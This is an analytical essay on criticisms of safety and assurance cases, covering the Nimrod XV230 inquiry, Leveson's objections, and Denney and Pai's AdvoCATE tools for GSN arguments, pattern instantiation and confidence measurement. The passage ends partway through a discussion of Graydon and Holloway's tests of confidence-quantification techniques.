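# Criticisms of assurance cases and how Ewen Denney's work responds

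## Assurance cases and the main criticisms of them

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. If its main claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Every case contains claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system, and evidence, such as test results, fault analyses and service records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to justify the claims. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and a regulator or customer decides whether to accept it.

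*Safety Cases*, by the York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The practice spread to the North Sea after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of July 1988. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018).

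Authors often draw the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), a diagram language from the University of York whose rules appear in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The software firm Adelard describes the diagram's purpose as breaking claims into smaller claims until the author can point directly at evidence. Suppose a company wants to fly a survey drone over a test range. The top box is a goal: "the drone is acceptably safe to fly over the range". A context box beside it gives the range's boundaries and defines "acceptably safe". A strategy below the goal, "argue over each hazard in turn", leads to a second level with one goal for the risk of hitting another aircraft and another for the risk of straying off the range. The third level contains solutions, GSN's word for evidence. The goal about straying might rest on a report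 of forty test flights in which the drone turned back at the boundary, plus an assumption that satellite positioning will work as well in service as in the tests.

Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai have worked on assurance cases at NASA's Ames Research Center, often for aviation and unmanned aircraft. With colleagues they built AdvoCATE, a software toolset for creating, checking and updating them. How much AdvoCATE can help depends on what is wrong with assurance cases, and the best-known account of their faults comes from an air accident.

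### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire extinguisher. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

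Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the report's executive summary, which gives the history of the aircraft's safety case. Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE's engineers left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot-air duct that later ignited XV230's fuel, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ's representatives signed the work off without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then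 had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have caught the danger and prevented the accident. The people preparing the actual one listed the fatal hazard as H73 but failed to assess it, so his statement that the safety case "missed the key dangers" is true of the result but slightly misleading about how it happened. They failed partly because nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of flying behind it was "safe anyway". They kept assuming this even after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

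*The Nimrod Review* also contained a dozen complaints about military safety cases in general, which Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The complaints fall into four kinds, and the most fundamental is assumed safety. Safety case writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, and they tended to reach the conclusion the customer wanted.

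Most of the complaints concern paperwork. Safety cases were long, obscure and expensive, and they treated trivial hazards at the same length as catastrophic ones. Some of the length was there to justify the price. Auditors checked whether the process had been followed but seldom whether the contents were right. Outsourcing made this worse, because the consultants who wrote the documents might never have seen the type of aircraft, and the people who flew and maintained it had no part in the work. Few at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew that the aircraft had a safety case. The documents described old aircraft as designed, took little account of wear, and were neither updated nor used once finished.

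Outsourcing may get more blame in this account than it deserves. In the speech, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod case "entirely outsourced", but the ministry's own team made the worst judgement in it, the "Tolerable" rating. Bringing the work in-house would have given it to people who also believed the aircraft was safe anyway.

The complaints were not new. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard many of them again when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector gave evidence that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Tim Kelly of York, a central figure in the development of GSN, had published his own list of traps in 2008, including that teams able to write a case often lack the skill to challenge one.

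Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended that the ministry keep them, on condition that it slimmed them down, wrote them in-house and gave front-line crews a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" to make plain that their purpose was to manage risk. The change mattered because a team that has to show "the system is safe" can stop after collecting favourable evidence. To show "the risks are controlled", wording he took from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid, a team must at least say what the risks are and which of them still need work.

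In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009), including a new approach to safety cases. The government did not adopt the new name. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the Review, still uses the term "Air System Safety Cases" in its manual, *MASSC*, though the manual has a chapter on the pitfalls that Haddon-Cave and Kelly described.

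### Leveson's argument

Haddon-Cave saw the Nimrod case as a good method badly used. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT who has worked on system safety for decades, thinks the problem starts with the method itself. She was a consultant to the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which recommended that the United States move towards the North Sea's safety case approach. Leveson disagreed, and said so in her May 2011 testimony to a Senate committee, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (Leveson, 2011). She made the argument more fully that November in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). In February 2014 she reduced it to four points in a thread titled *NYTimes* on a system safety mailing list (Leveson, 2014).

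Leveson starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already held and to interpret evidence in its favour. She told the senators that engineers who are asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, seldom look for evidence that it isn't, and often ignore such evidence when it turns up. Her 2011 paper uses "safety case" only for an argument for why the system is safe, and much of her criticism depends on that definition. It would apply less to a document that began from the risks, as Haddon-Cave wanted. According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), she advises developers to try to show when a system can become unsafe.

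Hardly any defenders of safety cases deny that confirmation bias is a problem. Habli and colleagues, for example, list it among the credible criticisms. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, went further and reported research showing that a case free of the bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce. The open question is whether other people can catch what a case's authors miss.

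Leveson's second premise is that reviewers cannot be relied on for this, because they suffer from the same bias. Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant who had helped to develop Britain's offshore regime in the 1990s, answered her in a review with the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He agreed that confirmation bias matters and argued that this is why the British and Australian regimes depend on a regulator who challenges the safety case hard. He complained that Leveson had relied on the Nimrod example and paid too little attention to the regulator's role. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, pointed out that no outside regulator ever examined the Nimrod safety case. The Air Force approved it internally, at a "customer acceptance conference".

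This is a good answer to the use of the Nimrod as evidence against safety case regulation. It answers the psychological criticism less well, because an independent regulator has less reason to want a favourable result but still starts from a document written to lead the reader to one. QinetiQ was also nominally independent. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds that competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they tend to be involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end, when the authors have already done most of their thinking.

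The bias has not been measured. Replying to Leveson on the mailing list, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested experiments to test how far reviewers can be primed to believe that a system is probably safe, how much worse they then perform, and whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses or gets in the way. In a separate thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another engineer wrote that assessors he respected worked the same way under both kinds of regime, and that companies presented the same material for the same equipment in each. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the bias is not specific to safety cases, and moving to a different kind of regulation would not remove it.

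Leveson also argues that if applicants may argue in any way they like, using any method of analysis, regulators have to be able to judge all of those arguments and methods. She described a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they accepted probabilistic arguments that the systems would meet their targets. When she asked how they could tell whether the probabilities were even reasonable, he had no answer.

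Countries also differ widely in how many offshore inspectors they have. By Leveson's figures, as of February 2014, the United Kingdom had about as many inspectors as offshore rigs. Norway's regulator had roughly 100 people working on compliance and audit for 105 installations, each with a master's degree or equivalent training. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or nearly 60 installations per inspector. These counts are not adjusted for the size of installations, so the true gap in workload may be smaller, but it would probably still be large enough to matter.

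Leveson's opponents largely agree with her on this point. Hopkins wrote that a safety case regime "will almost certainly fail" without a competent regulator to scrutinise the cases, that staff who can do this cost much more than ordinary inspectors, and that many jurisdictions had passed the legislation but neglected the other requirements. He quoted the head of the American offshore regulator as saying "We will do very few audits ourselves". Leveson concludes from these facts that the United States should not adopt safety cases, while Hopkins concludes that it should pay for a proper regulator. Leveson's argument is sound advice for an under-resourced government, but it does not show that the method fails where the resources exist.

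Leveson's alternative is prescriptive regulation, in which everyone must follow detailed rules based on past experience. Wilkinson pointed out that most real regimes mix prescription with safety cases. He also thought that rules suit some industries better than others. Leveson had cited the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which use no safety cases and have an excellent record, but the Navy is one organisation with a few classes of submarine. Offshore installations are nearly all different, and in his view rule-makers could never have kept up with their technology. Rae added on the mailing list that under prescription somebody still has to judge whether the rules fit the system, and there is no place to record that judgement. This seems to be the strongest reason to want a safety case for a new kind of aircraft, since there is little past experience to base rules on.

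### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Finally, Leveson argues that nobody has shown the method works better than the alternatives. In her 2011 paper she went further, stating that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. He was right about the missing source, but his data do not settle the matter. The series he cited begins in the late 1990s and the safety case regime began early in that decade, so the series has no data from before the regime for comparison.

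By 2014 Leveson was basing the comparison on civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules and has some of the best accident statistics of any industry. A few days earlier, in the same thread, she had called it "dicey at best" to link different countries' accident rates to their styles of regulation, because so much else differs between them. That warning applies equally to comparisons between industries.

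Few studies exist, and most of them record opinions. Britain's Health and Safety Executive evaluated its own offshore regulations and reported better targeting of safety spending, support from managers, greater confidence among workers and "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", though it acknowledged that the industry's own efforts after Piper Alpha had also played a part. A 2003 review by the consultants Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards; for some companies it was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were more mixed. The law professor Rena Steinzor, in *Lessons from the North Sea*, read the record differently and pointed to a British study that suggested alarming neglect of the physical equipment on which offshore safety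 depends.

The most careful attempt at a direct answer was a 2006 study for HSE, which looked at whether the 1999 regulations on major accident hazards had made sites on land safer. Hopkins reports that the researchers found "no direct evidence" of a reduced risk of major accidents. They added that they would not have expected to find any, because such accidents are so rare. The study therefore provides very little evidence either way, and Hopkins falls back on expert opinion, which is largely favourable. But most of these experts write, manage or regulate safety cases, so anyone who takes confirmation bias seriously should discount their testimony somewhat.

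*Ethical Assurance* (2021), which calls the benefits of safety cases inconclusive, gives a reason besides rarity, taken from the safety researchers Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli: industries develop safety cases so differently that it is hard to tell which feature of the case, or of the surrounding culture, made a difference.

Habli and colleagues, who defend safety cases, concede that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak" and warn of a crisis of legitimacy in their own field. The main earlier study, which David Rinehart and two co-authors wrote for NASA in 2017, had relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Habli and colleagues do not infer that safety cases are useless, because few safety activities of any kind have passed a proper test. They would rather ask whether a safety case does more good than the same money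 spent on something else, and in which circumstances.

They sketched a study to find out. It would compare three ways of justifying a piece of aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a detailed table of hazards, and the records that the existing aviation software standard requires. It would first assess whether the engineers come to understand better how software failures lead to hazards, then count safety events over five years of operation. They guessed that a more rigorous argument would change little for a familiar system such as wheel brakes, but would reduce the number of events for an aircraft that taxis itself. They admitted that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. No comparison of this kind seems to have followed, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still presents Haddon-Cave's and Leveson's criticisms as problems to solve.

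Habli and colleagues also judged that two decades of research in their own field, on notations, automation, formal logic and the measurement of confidence, had "not advanced a new theoretical understanding of the discipline". They cited papers by Denney and Pai under several of those headings, including one that Habli co-authored. They raised the possibility that the benefit of a safety case comes from the manual labour of building it, which researchers often treat as a weakness to eliminate. On this view, engineers who build the argument by hand have to understand their system, and might not if software built it for them.

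## Formal arguments, automated checking and confirmation bias

Denney and Pai see less value in manual work. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, they describe authors who copy and paste stock arguments and then struggle to keep hundreds of boxes consistent with a changing design. They expect automation to save time and produce fewer badly formed arguments. In *Safety Case Patterns* (2015), they add that engineers could spend the time saved on questions that need knowledge of the system, such as what evidence a claim requires.

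A program can check an argument only if it has an exact definition of one. Denney and Pai define the diagram as a graph and leave the text inside the boxes as ordinary English. AdvoCATE can therefore check how the boxes connect, but not whether the sentences in them are true.

### The formal definition

An argument structure is a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is the set of nodes, which are the boxes of a GSN diagram. The letter l stands for four labelling functions: l_t gives a node's type, l_d its text, l_m its metadata and l_s its status. There are six types: strategy (s), goal (g), evidence (e), assumption (a), justification (j) and context (c). The only status is "tbd", for a node that the author still has to develop. The arrow is the connector relation, so n → m means that a line runs from n to m. The connectors must form a finite forest, so an argument cannot loop back on itself and no node has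 two parents. A complete argument has a single root. Five more rules apply:

1. Every root is a goal: isroot(→, r) ⇒ l_t(r) = g.
2. Only strategies and goals have outgoing connectors: n → m ⇒ l_t(n) ∈ {s, g}.
3. A goal cannot connect directly to another goal: (n → m) ∧ [l_t(n) = g] ⇒ l_t(m) ∈ {s, e, a, j, c}.
4. A strategy cannot connect to another strategy or to evidence: (n → m) ∧ [l_t(n) = s] ⇒ l_t(m) ∈ {g, a, j, c}.
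5. Only goals and strategies can have the status "tbd": tbd ∈ l_s(n) ⇒ l_t(n) ∈ {g, s}.

In the survey drone example, rule 3 stops the author from connecting "the drone is acceptably safe to fly over the range" directly to the goal about straying. The author must put a strategy between them, giving some reason why the smaller claims add up to the larger one. Denney and Pai acknowledge that practising engineers often skip this step or let two goals share a piece of evidence. AdvoCATE normally reports both as warnings and reserves errors for worse faults, such as a cycle or a second root. Users can change these settings or turn a check off.

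### Filling a pattern from a table

An argument pattern is an argument with parameters to be filled in, as in "Hazard {h1} is mitigated". A pattern can also specify the minimum and maximum number of times a branch is repeated, and how many of a set of alternatives can be chosen. Formally it is a tuple ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩, in which p gives the parameters, m the repetition ranges and c the choice ranges. Patterns may contain loops, because a hazard may break down into smaller hazards of the same kind.

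A pattern must meet three conditions to be usable. Every loop must have an exit. A repeated branch of fixed text must lead to a node with a parameter, because otherwise the data would not determine how many copies to make. Finally, a node may have several parents in the pattern but only one in the finished argument.

The data comes in a table with a column for each parameter. Each row describes one path through the pattern and starts with a "join point", the place in the argument built so far where the new branch belongs. AdvoCATE goes through the rows in order, fills in the blanks, copies the fixed text between them and attaches the result.

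Denney and Pai did this with the hazard table of the Swift, an unmanned aircraft that NASA Ames was developing. One entry, "Loss of Bank A", is a failure within the flight-critical systems. A possible cause is electrical overload, the mitigation is wire sizing, and the resulting requirement is that wires bear the rated load plus a safety margin. AdvoCATE turns this entry into a chain: a goal that the hazard is mitigated, a strategy that covers its causes, a goal that the overload is managed, a strategy that cites the wire sizing, and a goal that the wiring requirement holds. The published excerpt of the table also lists a switch that can stick open but gives no mitigation for it. In the generated argument, the goal that this failure "is managed" has nothing beneath it, so the gap is easy to see.

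The wording of that goal is less reassuring because, before anyone has looked at the evidence, the pattern turns every hazard in the table into a claim that somebody has dealt with it. The pattern therefore builds in something close to the habit that Leveson and Haddon-Cave criticized.

*Safety Case Patterns* includes a theorem, with a sketched proof, that the algorithm produces a correct instance of the pattern if the pattern meets the three conditions and the table fits the pattern. The theorem does not guarantee that the table is right. If an engineer enters a useless mitigation, AdvoCATE will produce a well-formed argument that relies on it. Denney and Pai suggest that reviewers could look for fallacies in the pattern, which is much smaller than the argument generated from it. That would be a good way to catch faulty reasoning that recurs throughout a case, but someone would still have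 to check the table. Colleagues at Ames used the method on a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft and generated well over 2,000 nodes from more than 500 requirements.

### Turning a proof into an argument

Engineers usually cite a formal proof about their software in a single evidence box. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai object that this gives readers no way to judge whether to trust the tool that produced the proof or whether the result is relevant to the claim. They prefer to set out the tool's reasoning as part of the argument.

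Their example is AutoCert, which analyses source code in two phases. It first infers properties of the code and generates "verification conditions", logical statements that must hold if the code meets its requirement. Automated theorem provers then try to prove them. AdvoCATE puts AutoCert's output into a data table and uses the table to fill in a pattern. The required property becomes a goal, the smaller properties and verification conditions become goals below it, and the proofs become evidence. The pattern has a separate branch for properties that AutoCert cannot break down and that a human must inspect.

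The claim about the Swift's autopilot was that the software controlling the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft, was correct. An engineer first had to restate this in AutoCert's language, as the claim that a particular output variable has the property of being the desired aileron value. This seems narrower than the English, because a controller might compute the right kind of quantity and still be badly tuned. The pattern therefore adds a goal that the translation is valid. No theorem prover can settle that goal, but a reviewer can see it and ask what supports it, which might never happen if the argument had only a single box marked "proof".

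### Checks, queries and counts

Each time an author saves a diagram, AdvoCATE checks it for the faults already described and for duplicate identifiers and incomplete parameters. Authors can also write their own checks, such as one that tests whether every goal eventually leads to evidence. Denney and Pai ran this check on a part of the Swift case about the aircraft's nose pitching down unexpectedly during landing. The argument failed the check, and AdvoCATE listed the goals responsible.

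Queries use the metadata that authors attach to nodes, such as a hazard's severity or the regulation behind a requirement. Denney and Pai queried the same fragment for every goal that dealt with a regulation, along with everything below those goals, and got two branches, both unfinished. A query can only find what authors have labelled, so a catastrophic hazard labelled with the wrong severity won't appear in a search for catastrophic hazards.

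In *AdvoCATE*, Denney, Pai and Pohl give the clearest account of the size of a real case. They counted the nodes in a fragment of the Swift safety case that ran from the top-level claim down to the software. They had written part of the fragment by hand and generated the rest from AutoCert.

| Type of node | Number | Still to be developed |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 220 | 63 |
| Strategies | 107 | 13 |
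| Contexts | 133 | |
| Evidence | 65 | |
| Assumptions | 5 | |
| Justifications | 3 | |
| Total | 533 | |

The main summary figure is claim coverage, the share of goals that are developed, which is 0.71 (157 of 220). A manager can use it to see how much work remains, but it is a poor measure of safety because a goal about a trivial hazard counts as much as one about a catastrophic hazard. It can also hide an uneven distribution of claims. Of the three high-level requirements in the fragment, one had 182 claims and the other two had one each.

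The small number of justifications is more worrying. The authors used 107 strategies but recorded only three justifications, so for nearly all of the reasoning steps, the diagram does not separately state why the step was appropriate. The five rules allow this because they do not require justifications.

Denney and colleagues presented these metrics as an attempt to answer critics who said safety cases had no basis for measurement. Denney and Pai claimed less in their later paper on the toolset, writing that the metrics "do not directly address this problem", though they saw them as a first step. They also report that regulators later scrutinized safety cases they had created for real systems. But they call the benefits of automation a hypothesis, based partly on their own experience, and offer no comparison with cases written by hand.

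### Starting from what can go wrong

The methods described so far check an argument that somebody has already decided to make. AdvoCATE also has tools for an earlier stage, and these come closer to what Haddon-Cave and Leveson wanted. Denney and Pai mention that they had added hazard tables and bow tie diagrams to the software as artefacts in their own right.

A bow tie diagram has a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths between them. For the survey drone, the event might be crossing the boundary of the range. Causes include losing satellite positioning and an operator loading the wrong map, and consequences include hitting another aircraft and falling on a road. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and barriers on the right, such as a device that cuts the engine, are meant to limit the harm.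 Each bow tie shows part of a larger model, the safety architecture, which covers how causes lead to hazards and harm across the whole operation, and the barriers between them.

Suppose the engineers rely on the drone to turn back automatically at the boundary. In the GSN version of this example, the assumption that satellite positioning would work was a small box beside the test results. In the bow tie, the loss of positioning is a cause with its own path, and the engineers have to ask what barriers are on that path. The automatic turn can't be one of them, because it depends on satellite positioning.

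Bow tie diagrams partly answer the charge that safety cases assume safety, because an engineer drawing one has to begin with causes and accidents, and a path without barriers looks like a flaw. The method does not help with causes that nobody thought of, and people who believe a system is "safe anyway" can still draw barriers that would not work, as easily as they could write a favourable claim in a GSN box.

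### The Nimrod hazard log as a test

To see how much these tools could do, suppose BAE's engineers had kept the Nimrod's hazard log in AdvoCATE, with each hazard's status as metadata. Neither Denney and Pai nor Haddon-Cave proposed this example.

At the 2004 handover meetings, anyone in the room could have run a query that listed every "Open" hazard, including H73. BAE could hardly have presented the job as finished, and QinetiQ's representatives would have had the list. This would have been a real benefit, but a well-kept spreadsheet would have been enough to provide it.

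Then the ministry's team rated H73 "Tolerable". The same query would no longer have listed it, and any count of resolved hazards would have gone up. No structural check could have shown that the rating was wrong, because the mistake was in the node's content. A stricter rule might have helped a little. Denney and Pai give the example of checking that certain kinds of claim have at least two independent lines of evidence, and the ministry could have required this for every hazard that might destroy an aircraft. But a team convinced that the Nimrod was safe could have cited thirty years of flying as one line and an optimistic analysis as the other.

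A bow tie diagram would probably have helped more. It would have traced the path from a fire in that unreachable, unprotected part of the fuselage to the loss of the aircraft, and shown very few barriers along it. The team might still have argued that a fire was too unlikely to matter, but the lack of barriers would have been plain to see.

### Whether formality helps

Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher who later joined NASA Langley, doubted that research on formalising assurance arguments was solving a real problem. For *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), he searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise these arguments and selected 20 papers. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. He may have missed some work, because he selected the papers alone and looked at only the first sixty results when a search returned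 too many. However, he was listing the kinds of proposal that existed, so he did not need a complete count.

Several of the papers were by Denney, Pai and their colleagues. Graydon noted that in 2009 Denney and two co-authors had hoped to generate a comprehensive safety case for a program, but by 2012 the group was generating only the parts that came from proofs about software. He doubted that this saved much effort, since the usual alternative is to cite the proof in one box. He also pointed out that in their paper on queries, the group did not argue that queries were worth the effort of labelling all the nodes, compared with a simple text search. More generally, he worried that few of the managers, operators and maintenance engineers who need to understand a safety case can read formal logic.

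Denney and Pai replied in a footnote that their formal model covers the structure of the diagram and leaves the contents of the nodes informal. They wrote that the literature had sometimes misunderstood this distinction, and cited Graydon. The reply addresses part of the worry about readers, because most of an AdvoCATE diagram is in English. The complaint seems unfair to Graydon, who separates formal syntax from symbolic language and from deductive logic, and discusses two of their papers under the heading "Formally-Specified Syntax". The footnote also does not answer his main point, which was the lack of evidence.

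John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had proposed going further than Denney and Pai. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) asked how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice if a sound safety case were altered slightly to make it unsound. He proposed writing the claims themselves in logic, so that a theorem prover could check the reasoning and reviewers could concentrate on the evidence. He tried this on a small published example with three hazards. The prover checked it in seconds and listed every human judgement on which the conclusion depended.

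Those judgements enter as axioms. When a reviewer is satisfied with the hazard analysis, for example, somebody adds a statement that the document is good, and the prover takes it as true. Rushby acknowledged this limit, writing that formal methods should not try to replace human judgement in identifying hazards. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ's uninformed sign-off would have become one of these axioms and the prover would have accepted it, though Rushby's method would at least have left a clear record of who had vouched for what.

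The value of machine checking depends on how often real safety cases fail because of bad logic. Rushby said he did not know how often this happens, and he called experiments on the benefits the most important task for the future. Five years later Graydon was still asking for such experiments. In the Nimrod case, the conclusion followed well enough from the ratings, but one of the ratings was wrong, which suggests that logic may be the smaller problem.

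Haddon-Cave and Kelly raised a different worry, that GSN itself can be self-fulfilling, overcomplex and falsely reassuring. Automatic generation could make all of this worse. An argument with 2,000 boxes looks carefully thought out, even if a program made most of it from a table in a few moments. AdvoCATE partly remedies complexity by folding a branch into a single box that readers can open. The folded box counts as undeveloped if any node inside it is undeveloped, so an author cannot hide unfinished work this way, but the check does not catch bad work that looks finished.

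### Looking for reasons to doubt

The more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to make people look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from evidence to claim. Assurance 2.0, which Rushby later developed with Robin Bloomfield, makes this search central to building a case. The author of a claim has to ask what would make it false, record the doubt and either answer it or change the claim.

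Denney and Pai also recommend that engineers who have drafted an argument look for fallacies, gaps in knowledge, counter-evidence and defeaters, and then revise the argument. But they note that recording these may require extensions to GSN, and that evaluating an argument remains largely a human activity. The automation they describe is mostly for building arguments and checking their structure, so an engineer who uses only the automated parts of AdvoCATE will get much more help with making a case than with attacking it.

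Other researchers have put more emphasis on challenging the argument. Denney and Pai describe DiaSAR, a tool by Tangming Yuan, Tim Kelly and colleagues for reviewing GSN arguments as a dialogue. Reviewers can question or challenge a node and add counter-arguments, and the tool records the exchange and which nodes the participants have accepted or withdrawn.

For H73 the obvious defeater was the duct rupture of November 2004. If a rule had required any such event to be recorded in the safety case as a defeater, someone would have had to explain in writing why the rupture did not undermine the "Tolerable" rating. Bias could still have affected the explanation, because the people writing it would have believed that the aircraft was safe. The search for defeaters is therefore likely to work best when someone outside the team raises the challenges and has the power to keep a doubt open. AdvoCATE's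 queries would then be more useful than they are for the original argument, because a regulator could start from a list of unanswered doubts.

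## Measuring confidence in an assurance case

A regulator with a list of unanswered doubts still has to decide whether the case is good enough to accept, and a conventional case gives little help. A GSN diagram shows which evidence supports which claim, but not how strongly. In the survey drone's diagram, the evidence box would look much the same whether it cited four test flights or forty thousand. *Certus* (2025), which introduces a language for rating confidence, criticizes notation for the same reason.

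Engineers can add a second argument to an assurance case to explain why the first deserves confidence. In 2011, Denney, Pai and Habli pointed out in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* that the regulator then has to judge whether one qualitative argument gives enough confidence in another. They proposed supplementing the argument with a numerical measure of confidence.

### What the number could mean

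"Confidence" can mean at least three things. The first is the probability that the system has some property, such as the probability that the drone will stay inside the range on its next flight. The second is how strongly somebody believes a claim. An engineer might put the probability for the drone at 0.999 but be only 70% sure that the true figure is that high. The third is the soundness of the argument, which is whether the conclusion would follow if all the evidence were good. A sound argument can therefore rest on a test report that nobody trusts. The drone can also be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor.

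People vary widely in how strongly they believe a claim. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes how Robin Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts how likely an example system was to fail. After the experts had seen one another's views and revised their own, three still doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate, and the average estimates of the other nine seem to have ranged over two or three orders of magnitude. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance Cases with CLARISSA* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

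### The 2011 proposal

Denney, Pai and Habli took their example from an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA Ames. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The calculation depends on a Pitot probe, a sensor that measures the airflow. The evidence for the claim was the probe's datasheets, wind tunnel data on its calibration, a review of the formula by the aircraft's designers, and a proof from AutoCert that the code matched the specification.

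They began by listing what could be wrong. The probe might fail, the specification might contain the wrong formula or a bad calibration constant, or the proof might be faulty. The smaller claims might not establish the larger one, and the stated context might not fit.

Each of these doubts became an input to a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Every quantity is a level of confidence between 0 and 1, divided into five bands from "very low" (below 0.2) to "very high" (0.8 and above). For each input, the analyst chooses a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. The mean is the analyst's confidence in that input, and the variance represents how unsure the analyst is about the mean. For example, a 90% confidence level in the calibration experiment becomes a mean of 0.9.

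The network then combines the inputs by weighted averages. If a quantity depends on others with values xᵢ and weights wᵢ, its distribution has

mean = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ and variance = 1 / Σwᵢ.

Confidence that the computation is correct, for instance, depends on the specification and the proof, each with a weight of 100. Its mean is the average of the two, and its variance is 1/200. The final output is a probability for each band of confidence in the main claim. In the published example, these were about 13% for "medium", 64% for "high" and 23% for "very high".

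This puts very different things on one scale. The probe's failure rate is a property of the system, trust in the proof is a belief held by the people who built the theorem prover, and whether the smaller claims are sufficient is a question about the argument. It is hard to say what an average of the three measures. Denney and colleagues said that the choice of probabilities, the weights and the independence assumptions still needed justification. They also gave no rule for how much confidence is enough.

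### A small illustration

Independence matters more than it may seem. As an illustration, using figures that are not from these papers, suppose a system is safe only if ten claims are all true, and the engineers have 0.95 confidence in each.

| How the claims are related | Probability that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 |
| All true or all false together | 0.95 |
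| Never more than one false at a time | 0.50 |

The ten claims might all hold or all fail together if they relied on the same flight simulator. A diagram that shows only the claims doesn't indicate which row applies.

The calculated confidence also depends on how finely the author divides the argument. If the author merges the ten independent claims into five and the engineers again give each one 0.95, the result rises to 0.77. With twenty claims it falls to 0.36, although the system is the same. In principle the engineers should give a broader claim a lower figure, but people who rate their confidence as "very high" are unlikely to adjust it so carefully.

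Averaging the claims' probabilities avoids this problem but creates a worse one. If ten claims each have a probability of 0.95, their average is 0.95 however they are related. If the engineers then discover that one claim is false, the average falls only to 0.855, although the probability that all ten are true is now zero.

### Graydon and Holloway's tests

Graydon and his colleague Michael Holloway found this kind of failure in published techniques. Their 2016 paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 techniques from 15 papers, including the 2011 proposal. Five used Bayesian networks, six used other theories of uncertain evidence and one used weighted averages alone. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the published example. They then changed the inputs to describe a situation where the sensible answer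 was fairly obvious, and looked at what the technique produced.

They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. They found none for the other three, but two of those papers had no worked example to reproduce, and the example in the third was a poor basis for variations.

To test the 2011 proposal, they supposed that engineers had seen the Pitot probe fail more often than its limit allowed, and set confidence in its reliability to almost zero. The autopilot needs the probe, so confidence in the claim ought to collapse, but the most likely band only moved from "high" to "medium", and "high" still had a probability of 34.5%. This happened because the proposal averages confidence. In their reconstruction, the probe has a quarter of the weight in the final average, so even complete distrust of it can lower that average by at most a quarter of the scale. They had to find the weights by trial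 and error, but other plausible weights would only change the size of the problem.

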